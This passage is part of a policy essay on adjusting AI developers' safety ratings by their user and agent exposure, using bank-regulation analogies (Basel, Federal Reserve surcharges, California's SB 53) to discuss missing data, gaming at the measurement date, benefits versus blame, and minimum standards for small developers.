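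Several other results each depend on a single choice. Under the tenfold conversion, Anthropic contributes the least whichever weights the rater uses. Under the straight line, OpenAI contributes the most whenever the weights are unequal. Under both conversions, Mistral contributes more than xAI if the rater ignores users and less if the rater counts them.

Even the order of OpenAI and Anthropic is less certain than it looks. The table uses Claude Opus 4.7 for Anthropic, not the stronger Mythos Preview. If Anthropic's best model were 1.5 points ahead of OpenAI's on Epoch's index, instead of 3.2 points behind, the two companies would tie under the straight line with capability weights. The uncertainty ranges around the scores are several times wider than that. Anthropic may also have more exposure than OpenAI to harms caused by agents. If their models were equally dangerous, about 1.2 times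 as much exposure would reverse the order for those harms under the straight line.

The guess about Mistral's user numbers also matters in one case. Under the tenfold conversion with user weights, Mistral would pass OpenAI if it had about 9 million weekly users instead of 8 million. People running private copies of its open models could easily account for the extra million.

All these products assume that harms add up, so they don't apply to misuse by attackers who can choose freely between developers.

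### Missing and secret data

A rater can hardly weight companies by exposure if the companies don't publish their exposure figures. Only two of the four companies in the table have a published chatbot user count that is relevant to the calculation, and no company publishes its agent-hours.

Bank regulators faced this problem too, and they got the data they needed by requiring banks to report them in a common format. The Basel Committee expects national authorities to make every bank larger than €200 billion publish all of the committee's 13 indicators. US banks with $100 billion or more in assets report their figures every quarter on a standard form to the Federal Reserve, which notes that the data are often unavailable from any other source.

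The Future of Life Institute can't require companies to disclose their size, and four of the nine companies didn't answer its voluntary survey. It could still ask for three or four numbers, such as average weekly users, agent-hours and the number of outside companies that host a developer's models. If a company didn't reply, the institute could use the top of a plausible range for each number. A company with a modest number of users would then have a reason to publish the true figure.

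Regulators can also use confidential figures. Under SB 53, companies give California summaries of their risk assessments for models they use internally. These summaries are confidential, according to a California Legislature analysis of the bill. A regulator could similarly use confidential agent-hours and publish only the band each company falls in. Outsiders would have to trust the regulator's calculations, but they would know more than they do now.

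AI companies, like banks, would have an incentive to make their numbers look small on the measurement date. The Federal Reserve proposes using annual averages for some indicators, so that banks gain less from temporary changes at the end of the year. Annual averages would also suit AI, where a company might otherwise pause a large internal run of agents for the week of the survey.

Raters can also use wide size bands. If each band spans a factor of ten, a rater needs only a rough estimate of a company's size, unless the company is near the edge of a band.

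### Benefits and blame

A larger developer also does more good. If a billion people get useful help from a chatbot, it seems unfair to count only the harms that come with its size.

This is a good reason not to treat risk contributed as a verdict on a company. In the simplest case,

net benefit = users × (benefit per user − harm per user)

so if each user gains more than the harm their use causes, a company with ten times the users does ten times as much net good. Size makes a good product better for the world and a bad one worse. The calculation gets harder when different people receive the benefits and the harms, as when a cyberattack hits someone who has never used the model.

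Risk contributed still matters because it shows where extra care would prevent the most harm. In the basic example, a 10% cut in the leak rate prevents 200 harms a year at the large, careful developer and 20 at the small, careless one. If the improvement costs each of them $1 million, the larger company spends $5,000 per harm prevented and the smaller one spends $50,000. The benefits the larger company provides don't change this comparison, as long as the safeguard doesn't make its product less useful.

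The Fed considered a method that would set extra capital at the level where the social cost of one more unit equals its social benefit. It used expected impact instead, while acknowledging that every available method is highly sensitive to its assumptions. A full cost-benefit rating of AI companies would require estimating the value people get from chatbots and coding agents, which may be even harder than estimating harm.

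People may also object that a careful company shouldn't get a bad mark for being popular. Contributing to a harm is different from being to blame for it, and a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still contribute more harm than any other developer because so many people use its products.

The objection is strong against multiplying conduct by exposure and calling the result a "safety grade", but much weaker against publishing exposure separately. Being on the Basel list does not mean a bank has done anything wrong, and it must hold extra capital because of its importance. A rater could likewise keep the grade as a judgement of conduct and call the other figure "exposure" or "reach", never "danger".

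A company can be responsible for its size, though, because it chooses when to release a model and how quickly to expand its use. If it knows that its safeguards fail often and triples its users anyway, it deserves some blame for the extra harm, and a grade for conduct could reasonably include that decision.

### Small careless developers

Weighting by size seems to excuse a careless company if few people use its products. With user weights and the straight-line conversion, Mistral contributes about a fiftieth as much risk as OpenAI, despite having the worst grade in the Index. A small developer might conclude that it doesn't need to take precautions until it grows.

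Bank rules avoid this by adding the extra requirement to a minimum that applies to every bank. In the Federal Reserve's formula, the basic capital requirement cancels out, so the extra amount doesn't depend on the minimum. A small bank that falls below the minimum is still breaking the rules, however little damage its failure would do.

A rating could work the same way. Every developer would have to meet the same minimum standard to pass, and greater size could only make the standard stricter. Mistral would still get an F regardless of how many users it had. Similarly, SB 53 imposes some duties on every frontier developer and the rest only on those above the revenue threshold.

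The minimum should also be higher for any developer whose models exceed a dangerous capability threshold, even if it has few users, because attackers may look for the easiest model to misuse.

Small developers can also outgrow their ratings between updates. The bank list published in November 2026 uses data from the end of 2025, and Gandel reported that its new requirements take effect on 1 January 2028, two years after the data. That delay is tolerable for banks because they change slowly. Anthropic's count of customers bringing in at least $100,000 rose more than twelvefold in one year, so an AI rater on the banks' timetable would be setting standards from badly outdated data. The Index should at least update exposure with each edition, and a developer whose users have grown tenfold since the last edition should have its standard raised at once.
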